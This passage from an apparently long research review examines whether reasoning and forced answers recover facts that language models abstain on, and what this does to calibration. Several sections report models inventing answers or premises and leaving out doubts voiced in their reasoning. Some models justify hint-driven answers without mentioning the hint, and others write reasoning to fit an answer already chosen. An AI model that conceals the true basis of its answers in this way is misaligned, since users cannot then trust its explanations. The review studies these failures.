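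Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. The gap would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly produced better guesses. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

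These figures do not measure the recovery of abstentions. The researchers left out replies that made no attempt, which were rare, so the model had first answered incorrectly on most of the recovered facts. If a model abstains mainly on facts it has not stored, reasoning will recover far fewer of its abstentions.

*Thinking to Recall* separates the effect of extra computation from that of the written content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Real reasoning raised it to 27.9 and 56.9 per cent, so the filler produced at least three quarters of the gain. Some of this may be because the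 model performs better in its reasoning mode whatever it writes there. But repeated filler also beat a single "Let me think.", so the extra computation must have helped. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified declined once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning mattered more over many attempts, where real reasoning reached correct answers that filler did not. The researchers extracted the related facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, with reasoning turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given the facts about earlier kings from its own reasoning, but named the seventh king when given filler.

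The researchers also found that answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Much of this gap probably comes from question difficulty, since a model is more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly when the subject is obscure. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the gap was much smaller but still present.

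### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A model that benefits from some reasoning does not necessarily benefit from more. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise the share of correct answers, but it often raised the share of wrong ones.

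As the models' reasoning grew to more than eight times its original length, their share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions where it had abstained with less reasoning. Even if its share of correct answers had also risen by 5 points, only about one in six of the added answers would have been right.

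One of its chains of thought shows how this can happen. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities for the year a researcher received an honour, then abstained. With more reasoning, it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then referred to the man's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could consult. It later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and add that the wrong answer appears earlier when the model reasons for longer. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through the short chains of thought and 17.2 per cent of the way through the long ones. But the long chains were eight times as long, so the wrong answer came later in them when counted in tokens. The figures therefore show that the model writes far more after first mentioning a wrong answer, not that it settles on one sooner.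 The researchers found that in this later text the model often repeats the answer alongside invented details.

By contrast, xAI's Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, however, 93.1 and 88.8 per cent of the avoided errors, respectively, became abstentions, and the rest became correct answers. In these models too, longer reasoning mainly changed how often they attempted an answer.

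Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the gains are limited. A model that reasons without looking anything up can only use information already stored in it. In the notation of information theory, if A is the right answer, p̂ the trained model and R its final reply to a given question, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; p̂)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

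1 − (I(A; p̂) + log 2) / log m

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible dates, and has stored nothing about it. The formula gives a failure rate of at least 88 per cent, however long the model reasons. This bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7 per cent of the time.

The theorem limits what reasoning can extract from a model, but not how much reasoning can improve on a direct reply. This is compatible with the large gains in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where the models had stored most of the facts. Zhao and colleagues note that switching reasoning on can still help, but that the gains level off as reasoning continues. A reasonable reading of both studies is that a moderate amount of reasoning finds most of what the model can recall, and that much of the reasoning beyond that only changes how willing the model is to answer.

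More reasoning helped when it could bring in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

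Longer reasoning helped with questions that combine several facts, but only to a limited extent. On FRAMES, a set of such questions, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points when their reasoning effort went from low to medium, and nothing more at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning off before it finished.

### Questions with missing premises

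Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare two reasoning models, a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 (a version of Qwen 2.5 32B), with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention performance was 24 per cent worse on average. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on the benchmark, but this figure comes from only these two pairs.

Reasoning training also made abstention worse in maths and science, where it is supposed to help most. For three of these datasets, the researchers took ordinary exam and school problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the information needed to answer it. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem. The training did improve their accuracy on the solvable problems.

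The main measure is abstention recall. Precision was generally high, so over-abstention was a smaller problem on this benchmark. A language model judged each final reply but not the reasoning before it. When the researchers also gave the judge the reasoning, it found many more expressions of uncertainty. The models had therefore often expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the reply, so a user who reads only the reply would not see them. Counting these doubts as abstentions lowered precision, so it would not solve the problem. For instance, s1.1 was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, which it also does on questions that have an answer.

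In a separate test, Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of s1.1 after between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Larger token budgets raised accuracy on answerable problems, but abstention recall fell on a set of unanswerable maths word problems and did not improve on the altered school problems. The DeepSeek version of Llama showed the same trend, while the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The cut-off itself cannot explain why abstention got worse as budgets grew, because if it provokes definite answers, it should do so most often with the smallest budgets.

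The researchers suspect that the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the result of each training stage. Abstention recall rose on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, when the model learned from example replies and from preferences between replies. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This fits the results of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose maths model almost never abstained unless its training penalised wrong answers.

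Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) describing when a model should not give a definite answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision. The prompt contained nothing about any particular question, so the models must already have been able to detect some of the flaws. The researchers think the prompt is useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

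### Invented answers and endless reasoning

A reasoning model can also fail to abstain by never finishing its reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open reasoning models on competition-style maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key quantity or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

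The 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly abstained on only 16.9 per cent of the problems. It invented an answer to 27.8 per cent, and on the other 55.3 per cent it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 47.2 per cent, invented answers to 16.6 per cent and failed to finish on 36.3 per cent. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation. In an unfinished attempt, the model wrote that the problem might not include enough information, then went back to guessing what the operation was.

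To find out how common such signs were, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked the model for its answer. In more than half of the endless attempts, it correctly abstained at least once. It could often also explain what was wrong with the problem. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the model's internal state. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

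These results show that the models had useful information about the flaw, but "err knowingly" is probably too strong. A model that is interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know", and a request to explain why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. The models also abstained at fewer of the interruptions, and with less confidence, in failed attempts than in successful ones. This looks more like a signal too weak to reach the abstention threshold than like full knowledge that the models ignored.

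Their remedy strengthens this signal. The classifier monitors the model's internal state while the model reasons. Once the estimated probability that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning about missing information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if the solution depends on them. The system can also end the reasoning early. The researchers tested this on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

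| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before (%) | Abstained, with the remedy (%) | Correct on solvable problems, before (%) | Correct, with the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

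The remedy's net benefit depends on how often users ask unsolvable questions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it adds about 53 correct abstentions per hundred unsolvable problems and loses about 2.5 correct answers per hundred solvable ones. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the remedy does net harm only when fewer than about one problem in 22 is unsolvable.

Most of the benefit came from the instruction. When Liu and colleagues removed it and only ended the reasoning early, abstentions still increased, but so did invented answers. For Qwen3-8B, invented answers rose from 16.6 to 30.3 per cent, while unfinished attempts fell from 36.3 to 10.6 per cent. Without the instruction, cutting off a model that is repeating itself therefore turns some unfinished attempts into invented answers.

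The classifier needs access to the model's internals, but *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reasoning. It counts occurrences of 102 phrases that suggest missing information, such as "impossible to determine", and divides the count by the length of the text so far to get a density. The user first runs the model on answerable questions and records the highest density in each chain of thought. With 99 such questions and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the stopping threshold is the 95th lowest of these maximums. The system then checks new reasoning every 250 tokens and stops it if the density exceeds the threshold. It can then abstain or ask the user for the missing details.

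This guarantees that the system stops no more than 5 per cent of answerable questions, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Harder questions might make a model voice more doubt and so cause more false alarms. The guarantee does not cover how many unanswerable questions the system will catch, although Xie and colleagues report especially significant gains in maths.

Another option is to change the training, as *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) does. It also compares models with people, who spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Four of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested, however, spent longer on unsolvable problems. The small Llama model, for example, used about 5,100 tokens on the average unsolvable problem and 3,400 on the average solvable one.

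### Newer models

Comparing a reasoning model with the chat model it was built from mixes the effect of reasoning with that of extra training. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoided this by using 13 models in which reasoning can be switched on and off. Their 300 unanswerable questions concern features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025. The answers were therefore missing from the older wiki pages that the models could search, and from the memory of any model whose training data ended early enough.

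When the models had no access to the wiki, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13, by 14 points on average, and significantly increased it in none. When they were given wiki passages, the effect varied by model. Accuracy on answerable questions sometimes improved while correct abstention fell, as also happened on AbstentionBench.

Most of the abstentions that disappeared were replaced by claims that the thing in the question did not exist. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the available wiki pages listed only older kinds of armour. With its reasoning on, Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armour. If the model had simply recognised the gap in its sources, it would have answered that they did not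 mention the item.

The amount of harm attributed to reasoning here depends on how these denials are counted. Thakur and colleagues treat them as failures, because the model cannot know that an item has not been added since its training. The result for reasoning changed when they counted denials as abstentions instead. Their prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and saying so might have prevented some of the denials. Still, a denial would give a false belief to a user who did not already know about the armour, so counting denials as failures seems better for most purposes.

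The researchers also found no significant relation between release date and correct abstention across 27 models that received wiki passages, although this result, too, changes if denials count as abstentions. Larger open models answered more questions correctly but were not significantly better at abstaining. Many of the 27 models are small or inexpensive, so the largest current systems may behave differently.

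For coding agents, which edit software on a user's behalf, abstaining means leaving the code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test in which agents received reports of bugs that did not exist. When the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini was raised from low to extra high, it correctly abstained in 65.8 per cent of cases instead of 61.5, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt made a larger difference, and the researchers conclude that developers need to tell agents that making no change is acceptable.

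## Whether the reasoning behind a recovered answer is sound

A model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. Suppose a problem states five facts:

1. Every pilot holds a licence.
2. Every pilot has insurance.
3. Ada holds a licence.
4. Ada works for the airline.
5. Everyone who works for the airline has insurance.

The hypothesis is that Ada has insurance, and facts 4 and 5 prove it. A model that first abstained might, when pressed, write that Ada holds a licence, so she is a pilot, so she has insurance. This is a fallacy, because fact 1 does not imply that only pilots hold licences. But the label, True, is correct, so a tester who checks only labels will count this as a successful recovery. Without fact 5, the same argument would still lead to True, even though the question would be unanswerable.

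With only two options, bad arguments will often reach the right label. If sound reasoning always succeeds and unsound reasoning succeeds half the time, the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning is chance-corrected recovery divided by recovery accuracy. For the commercial models' forced answers, 66 per cent of which were correct, this is 32/66, or about half. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, it is about one in ten. These figures may be too high, because a shortcut such as answering True whenever the hypothesis echoes several facts could be right more than half the time without proving anything.

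Ling and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of the original WakenLLM study, writing that "outputting true labels with flawed reasoning process can be a common problem". They calculated their final measures from labels alone. In their detailed prompt for guided stimulation, they also told the models to give only a label, so those recovered answers came with no written reasoning to check.

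In one printed example, the question is which of two fish tanks has more thermal energy, and the proposed answer is "the colder fish tank". The model wrote that the colder tank has less thermal energy, then declared the proposed answer proved. The answer key also lists "proved", so the reply counts as correct even though its argument contradicts its conclusion. The key appears to be wrong too.

### Feeding the earlier reasoning back

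WakenLLM did test the models' reasoning indirectly. It had six models write out their reasoning, then asked the questions again with that reasoning in the prompt. It did this in two stages, first with the questions that the model had originally failed, then with those that the first stage had moved to a wrong definite answer. As before, a conversion means reaching the correct label, even if that is "Unknown".

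In the second stage, adding the earlier reasoning lowered the conversion rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, made no difference in four, and raised the rate by 0.19 points in one. For GPT-4o on FOLIO, the rate was 44.40 per cent without the earlier reasoning and evidently fell to about zero with it. The reported fall of 44.77 points cannot be exactly right, because it is larger than the starting rate.

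Hardly any of these lost conversions were recovered answers, since 44.03 of the 44.40 points came from unanswerable questions that GPT-4o correctly moved to "Unknown". The model had first argued for a definite answer to these questions, and after seeing that argument again, it almost never withdrew the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* similarly found that models corrected fewer errors when they could see their own earlier solution. The prompt may also have contributed by telling the model that the label "could be worked out by the facts", which discourages the correct reply to an unanswerable question.

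In the first stage, the earlier reasoning raised the conversion rate in 13 combinations, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in two. The largest fall was 17.66 points, for the largest Llama model on FLD, and the largest rise was 14.59 points, for a small Qwen model on science questions. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the models' replies varied randomly between runs. The small Qwen model's selected set for FOLIO also had only 76 questions, so its gain of 14.48 points there amounts to 11 questions.

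These results suggest that the answers are unstable. If the written argument fully determined the answer, showing it to the model again should change little. But an answer's stability doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is valid, because a model could repeat the fallacy about Ada every time it reread the argument, or abandon a sound proof after one challenge. The second stage also used only reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, so it provides no evidence about the arguments behind successful recoveries.

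### Reasoning that ends in "Unknown"

In the later rewrite of the study, Ling and colleagues checked whether the commercial models' reasoning supported an answer when the models abstained on True/False problems. A separate classifier read each reasoning trace, which the model wrote before its label, and judged which conclusion it supported. It judged that 40.6 per cent of the traces ending in "Unknown" supported the right conclusion, 37.4 per cent supported a wrong one, and 22.0 per cent supported neither.

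The researchers argue that adding the "Unknown" option changes the models' labels much more than their reasoning. Across all questions, the option lowered label accuracy from 79.4 to 59.5 per cent, but the share of traces in which the classifier did not find the right conclusion rose only from 34.4 to 37.0 per cent.

This comparison is uneven, because an "Unknown" label always counts as wrong on these questions, while a trace that leans towards True or False at random counts as right half the time. Even if the models could do no better than guess on the questions they labelled "Unknown", label accuracy would still fall sharply and the classifier's error rate might barely change. The traces fit this explanation well: of those with a definite conclusion, 52.0 per cent supported the right one, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.26).

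The rise was larger on the questions that the models skipped, where the classifier's error rate went from 49.7 to 59.4 per cent when the option was available. These questions were about a third of the total, so they added about 3.4 points to the overall error rate, more than the net rise of 2.6. The option therefore seems to have made the reasoning worse as well as changing the label. The abstention on Kendra is one example.

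The classifier is not fully reliable either. Without the option, 20.6 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the classifier failed to find the right conclusion in 34.4 per cent of the traces. In at least 13.8 per cent of cases, then, the model gave the right label but the classifier did not find that conclusion in the trace, either because it misread the trace or because the model's answer did not match its reasoning. Random misreadings would pull the 52.0 per cent towards 50, so the true share of right conclusions could be higher, but probably not much higher. If the classifier reversed 15 per cent of the definite conclusions, the true share would be about 53 per cent.

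Another kind of misreading makes the traces look better than they are. In one published case, the researchers counted an argument that the hypothesis was unproven as reaching the answer "False", which would be correct whenever the dataset's label was False.

The original traces were right about as often as wrong, but the answers that Ling and colleagues got with their follow-up message were better than chance. Those answers therefore probably came mostly from new reasoning on the second attempt. There is little sign that the models had usually found the right answer the first time but not given it.

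### Looking for an overridden answer in the layers

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's internal state produces scores for the next word. The logit lens applies the same final conversion to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · N(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the internal state after layer ℓ, N is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a state into a score for every word. Comparing the scores for "True", "False" and "Unknown" at each layer roughly indicates which answer the model favours there.

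Ling and colleagues used this method to support the idea that later layers override a correct answer. To establish this, the lens would have to show the right label ahead in the middle layers and "Unknown" overtaking it later, and show this happening more often to right labels than to wrong ones. But they give no middle-layer readings for True or False, so their analysis does not identify a correct answer that later layers could override.

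The only evidence for such an answer comes from the traces, where the classifier found wrong conclusions almost as often as right ones. Even if later layers replaced these conclusions with "Unknown", they would have suppressed nearly as many errors as correct answers. Allowing for the classifier's mistakes changes this proportion only slightly.

Failing to read an answer from the middle layers does not disprove the idea, because earlier layers may encode an answer in a form that the final conversion cannot decode. But even a clear switch to "Unknown" would be hard to interpret, because the model's written reasoning is already part of its input when it writes its label. If the model has written that the facts do not settle the question, the later layers may only be turning that conclusion into a label.

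### Checking the steps

Grading each step is a more direct test of reasoning. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this with a theorem prover, a program that determines mechanically whether one statement follows from others. GPT-4o first translated the facts, the hypothesis and the model's steps into formal logic. The prover then checked whether the facts proved each step, refuted it or left it open. Finally, it checked whether the proved steps were enough to establish the answer. This sorts correct answers into four groups:

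| Steps | Do the proved steps establish the answer? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Sound reasoning |
| Some wrong or unsupported | Yes | The answer does not need the faulty steps |
| All correct | No | The written argument is incomplete |
| Some wrong or unsupported | No | The model may have been lucky |

The researchers collected 10,830 replies from ten models. On one problem, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both gave the right answer, but GPT-3.5's argument included two unsupported claims and one that contradicted the facts, and its remaining steps did not prove the conclusion. Overall, reasoning models wrote more coherent arguments than ordinary chat models, but the two groups' answers were about equally accurate. One of the three datasets contained only true hypotheses, so a model that always answered True would have scored 100 per cent on it.

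The prover was good at finding deliberate flaws. Zheng and colleagues altered standard proofs to produce 200 examples, split evenly among the four groups, and their method classified 99 per cent of them correctly. When asked to judge the same examples directly, GPT-4o classified 81 per cent correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent.

The method is less dependable on ordinary English. On FOLIO, the prover's verdict on the translated hypothesis matched the dataset's label only about 71 per cent of the time, mainly because the translation was difficult. The method also checks only whether a step follows from the facts, so a step can pass even if the reason the model gave doesn't support it. In the example about Ada, "Ada is a pilot" would fail, but "Ada has insurance" would pass because facts 4 and 5 prove it.

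Using a language model as the grader avoids the translation, but a correct answer may bias its judgement of the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes one grader that solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and missed that the steps were in a scrambled order. Another noted that the steps were reversed but excused this and gave full marks. An unrelated work also titled *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses stricter instructions for maths. It tells the grader to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid, even when the answer is correct, and lets it classify the flaw as random guessing or as justifying an answer chosen in advance. These categories would suit recovered answers well, but the grader may not follow the instructions.

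Knowing the right answer also doesn't reliably make a model better at checking steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the improvement in the twelfth was negligible. They also scored reasoning that the models wrote themselves, and knowing the answer improved all four models' scores on only one of four datasets.

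Ling and colleagues' results suggest that getting a model to the right label will not necessarily produce a sound argument. But their conclusion that flawed reasoning does not come from uncertainty about the answer is too strong. Finding errors in someone else's solution is a different task from writing one, and their scores for the models' own reasoning covered qualities such as informativeness and grammar rather than strict logical validity.

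A wrong step does not always make an argument unsound, though. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which earlier steps each conclusion depends on. In the reasoning-model traces it analyses, 79.6 per cent of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A further 6.0 per cent contributed to an answer that was still correct. A grader who counts every error would therefore reject many acceptable arguments, but checking only the answer would miss that 6.0 per cent.

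### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Even when an argument is valid, the model may not have used it to reach its answer. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer first and then writes an argument for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small open models and four yes/no tasks. They used the same averaging method as Luo and colleagues to find a direction that separates "yes" from "no" answers in each model's internal state just before it began to reason. They then used that direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

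The AUROC of this prediction was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The direction predicted the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. For example, the larger Gemma model got about 12 per cent of the anachronism questions wrong, yet the AUROC was 0.999, which means that many of its errors were predictable before it wrote any reasoning.

The prediction was weakest for logical deduction, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task overall, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. These results suggest that models often work out the answers to logic problems as they write, which is somewhat reassuring about recovered answers to such problems. For simple factual questions, there is more reason to suspect that the explanation comes after the model has settled on an answer.

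A model may start with an answer and still abandon it if the reasoning text supports another, so an early leaning does not prove that the model ignores its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 per cent of their correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms.

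The researchers also steered the models along the yes/no direction during reasoning, pushing them towards wrong answers. Some models then invented premises. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi changed its answer and wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. A prompt that insists on an answer is a much weaker intervention than steering, so it may cause these failures less often.

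*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that a model's written reasoning is more likely to misrepresent how the model reached its answer when its initial belief is weak. Models also tend to skip questions on which their initial belief is weak, so their explanations for recovered answers are probably less trustworthy than usual.

Another risk is that a model will follow an answer suggested in the prompt rather than the facts, as a small Llama model evidently did in the WakenLLM study. Ling and colleagues told the model that it had been wrong and supplied a label for each question. On FLD, correct answers to answerable questions made up 75.18 per cent of the selected set when every supplied label was right, and 0.36 per cent when every one was wrong.

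Reading a model's explanation may not reveal whether its reasoning is sound. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to the hinted option and justified it without mentioning the hint. A classifier applied to the model's internal state before the model wrote anything predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole explanation, and a classifier applied after the explanation did better.

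None of these studies grades the steps behind recovered answers, and none tests whether models wrote those steps to justify an answer they had already chosen. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used problems whose answers were True or False, but did not select those on which a model had first abstained. Their prover could check the reasoning on such problems if the models wrote it out. Testers could then remove a fact that the proof needs and ask again with the "Unknown" option available. A model that relied on the fact should abstain, while one that was justifying a guess might well give the same answer.

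## What happens to calibration

Few users will check the argument behind a recovered answer step by step, so most will judge the answer by how confident the model seems. Pushing the model past "Unknown" can make its confidence a poor guide. The model may state more confidence than its recovered answers deserve, or it may be no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The user also loses the warning that "Unknown" gave.

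### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 85 per cent confidence, gets 85 per cent of them right, and abstains on the other 40. When the user insists, it answers those too. It states 80 per cent confidence in them but gets only 45 per cent right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is 69 per cent, and its average confidence is 83 per cent. The original answers have no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the recovered ones have a gap of 35 points, so

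ECE = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

Before the model was prompted past "Unknown", the ECE was zero. It would still be zero afterwards if the model had given the same 40 answers with 45 per cent confidence. More than half of them would be wrong, but the user would know how far to trust them.

The AUROC is 0.72 in both versions, because 80 and 45 are both below 85. If the model had stated 85 per cent for every answer, the AUROC would fall to 0.5, while the ECE would rise only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16. The ECE therefore changes little even when the user can no longer tell the weaker group of answers from the stronger one. In each of these three versions, the 40 recovered answers all have the same confidence, so the user cannot tell which of them are right.

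If the push adds only 5 answers in every 100, the same 35-point gap adds less than 2 points to the overall ECE.

### The warning in an abstention

Abstention works as a two-level confidence rating, so it has an AUROC. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 per cent on answered questions and 60 per cent on skipped ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. For the three commercial models that Ling and colleagues tested, the gap was wider (91 against 57 per cent), which gives about 0.73. Both estimates assume that forcing answers to the skipped questions doesn't change accuracy on the others. Forcing an answer therefore loses little useful information from GPT-4o but a good deal from the three commercial models, unless their confidence provides the same information.

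The loss is larger when some questions are unanswerable. If half are, the chance that a question has no answer is 71 per cent when the commercial models abstain and 19 per cent when they give a definite answer. Once the user removes the option to abstain, every reply is a definite answer and the chance is 50 per cent for every question. Ling and colleagues say they want to preserve abstentions on unanswerable questions and object only to "undifferentiated" abstention.

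Confidence in a forced answer cannot easily replace the warning that "Unknown" provides, because a model that can choose only True or False must assign a probability of at least 50 per cent to one of them even when neither is right.

A prompt that says an answer exists has a similar effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30 per cent to True, 20 per cent to False and 50 per cent to Unknown, meaning that the facts don't settle the matter. If a user who knows the answer says that the facts do settle it, the model should raise True to 60 per cent. But if the user says this after every abstention, the message carries no information, and the probability of True should stay at 30 per cent.

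This error could be large. If the commercial models had stated 66 per cent confidence in their forced answers, that confidence would have matched their average accuracy on answerable questions. On an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, where recovery accuracy falls to about 19 per cent, the same confidence would be about 47 points too high.

### Output probabilities and temperature scaling

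Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's forced answers, which looks very good. But they got this ECE only after temperature scaling, a correction that makes extreme probabilities more moderate. A model gives each option a raw score z and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

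T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T brings them closer together. The researchers chose the T that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 separate questions with known answers, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. If the model originally gave 97 per cent to one option and 1 per cent to each of the other three, this T lowers the 97 per cent to about 50.

Scaling never changes which option is on top, so accuracy stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues say that the AUROC stays the same too, but this is strictly true only with two options. With four, scaling can leave an answer that started at 88 per cent, with one strong alternative, with higher confidence than an answer that started at 90 per cent, with the remainder split equally among its alternatives.

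The 0.90 is also hard to reconcile with their supplementary results for the 1,000 questions in the main experiment, where GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.746. The other three models show similar gaps, which the researchers do not explain. The table uses the supplementary results because they describe the forced answers themselves. Stated confidence is the rating each model chose from ten levels after seeing its own answer.

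| Model | T | ECE, raw probabilities | ECE, after scaling | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, scaled probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.159 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

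Without a correction, GPT-4o's probabilities were about as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, but they were much better for ranking the answers. The researchers also corrected the stated ratings by replacing each one with roughly the accuracy observed at that level on the separate questions. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.266 to 0.001, which is almost perfect calibration. The AUROC stayed at 0.546, so the corrected ratings were still almost useless for choosing which answers to trust.

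These figures cover every forced answer, including those to questions the models would have answered anyway. There is some reason to expect the scaled probabilities to stay calibrated on the skipped questions. If abstention depended only on this confidence and on chance, answers at 60 per cent confidence would be right 60 per cent of the time whether or not the model would have skipped the question. But abstention also depended on the stated ratings, which carry a little extra information about correctness, so the probabilities may be slightly too high for the skipped questions.

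This argument applies only to probabilities measured with the original prompt. Adding the abstention option changed the relative probabilities of the four real answers, more so on the skipped questions. DeepSeek's most probable real answer stayed the same on 92 per cent of the questions it answered and 67 per cent of those it skipped. A temperature fitted to one prompt may therefore be wrong for answers recovered with another.

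### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

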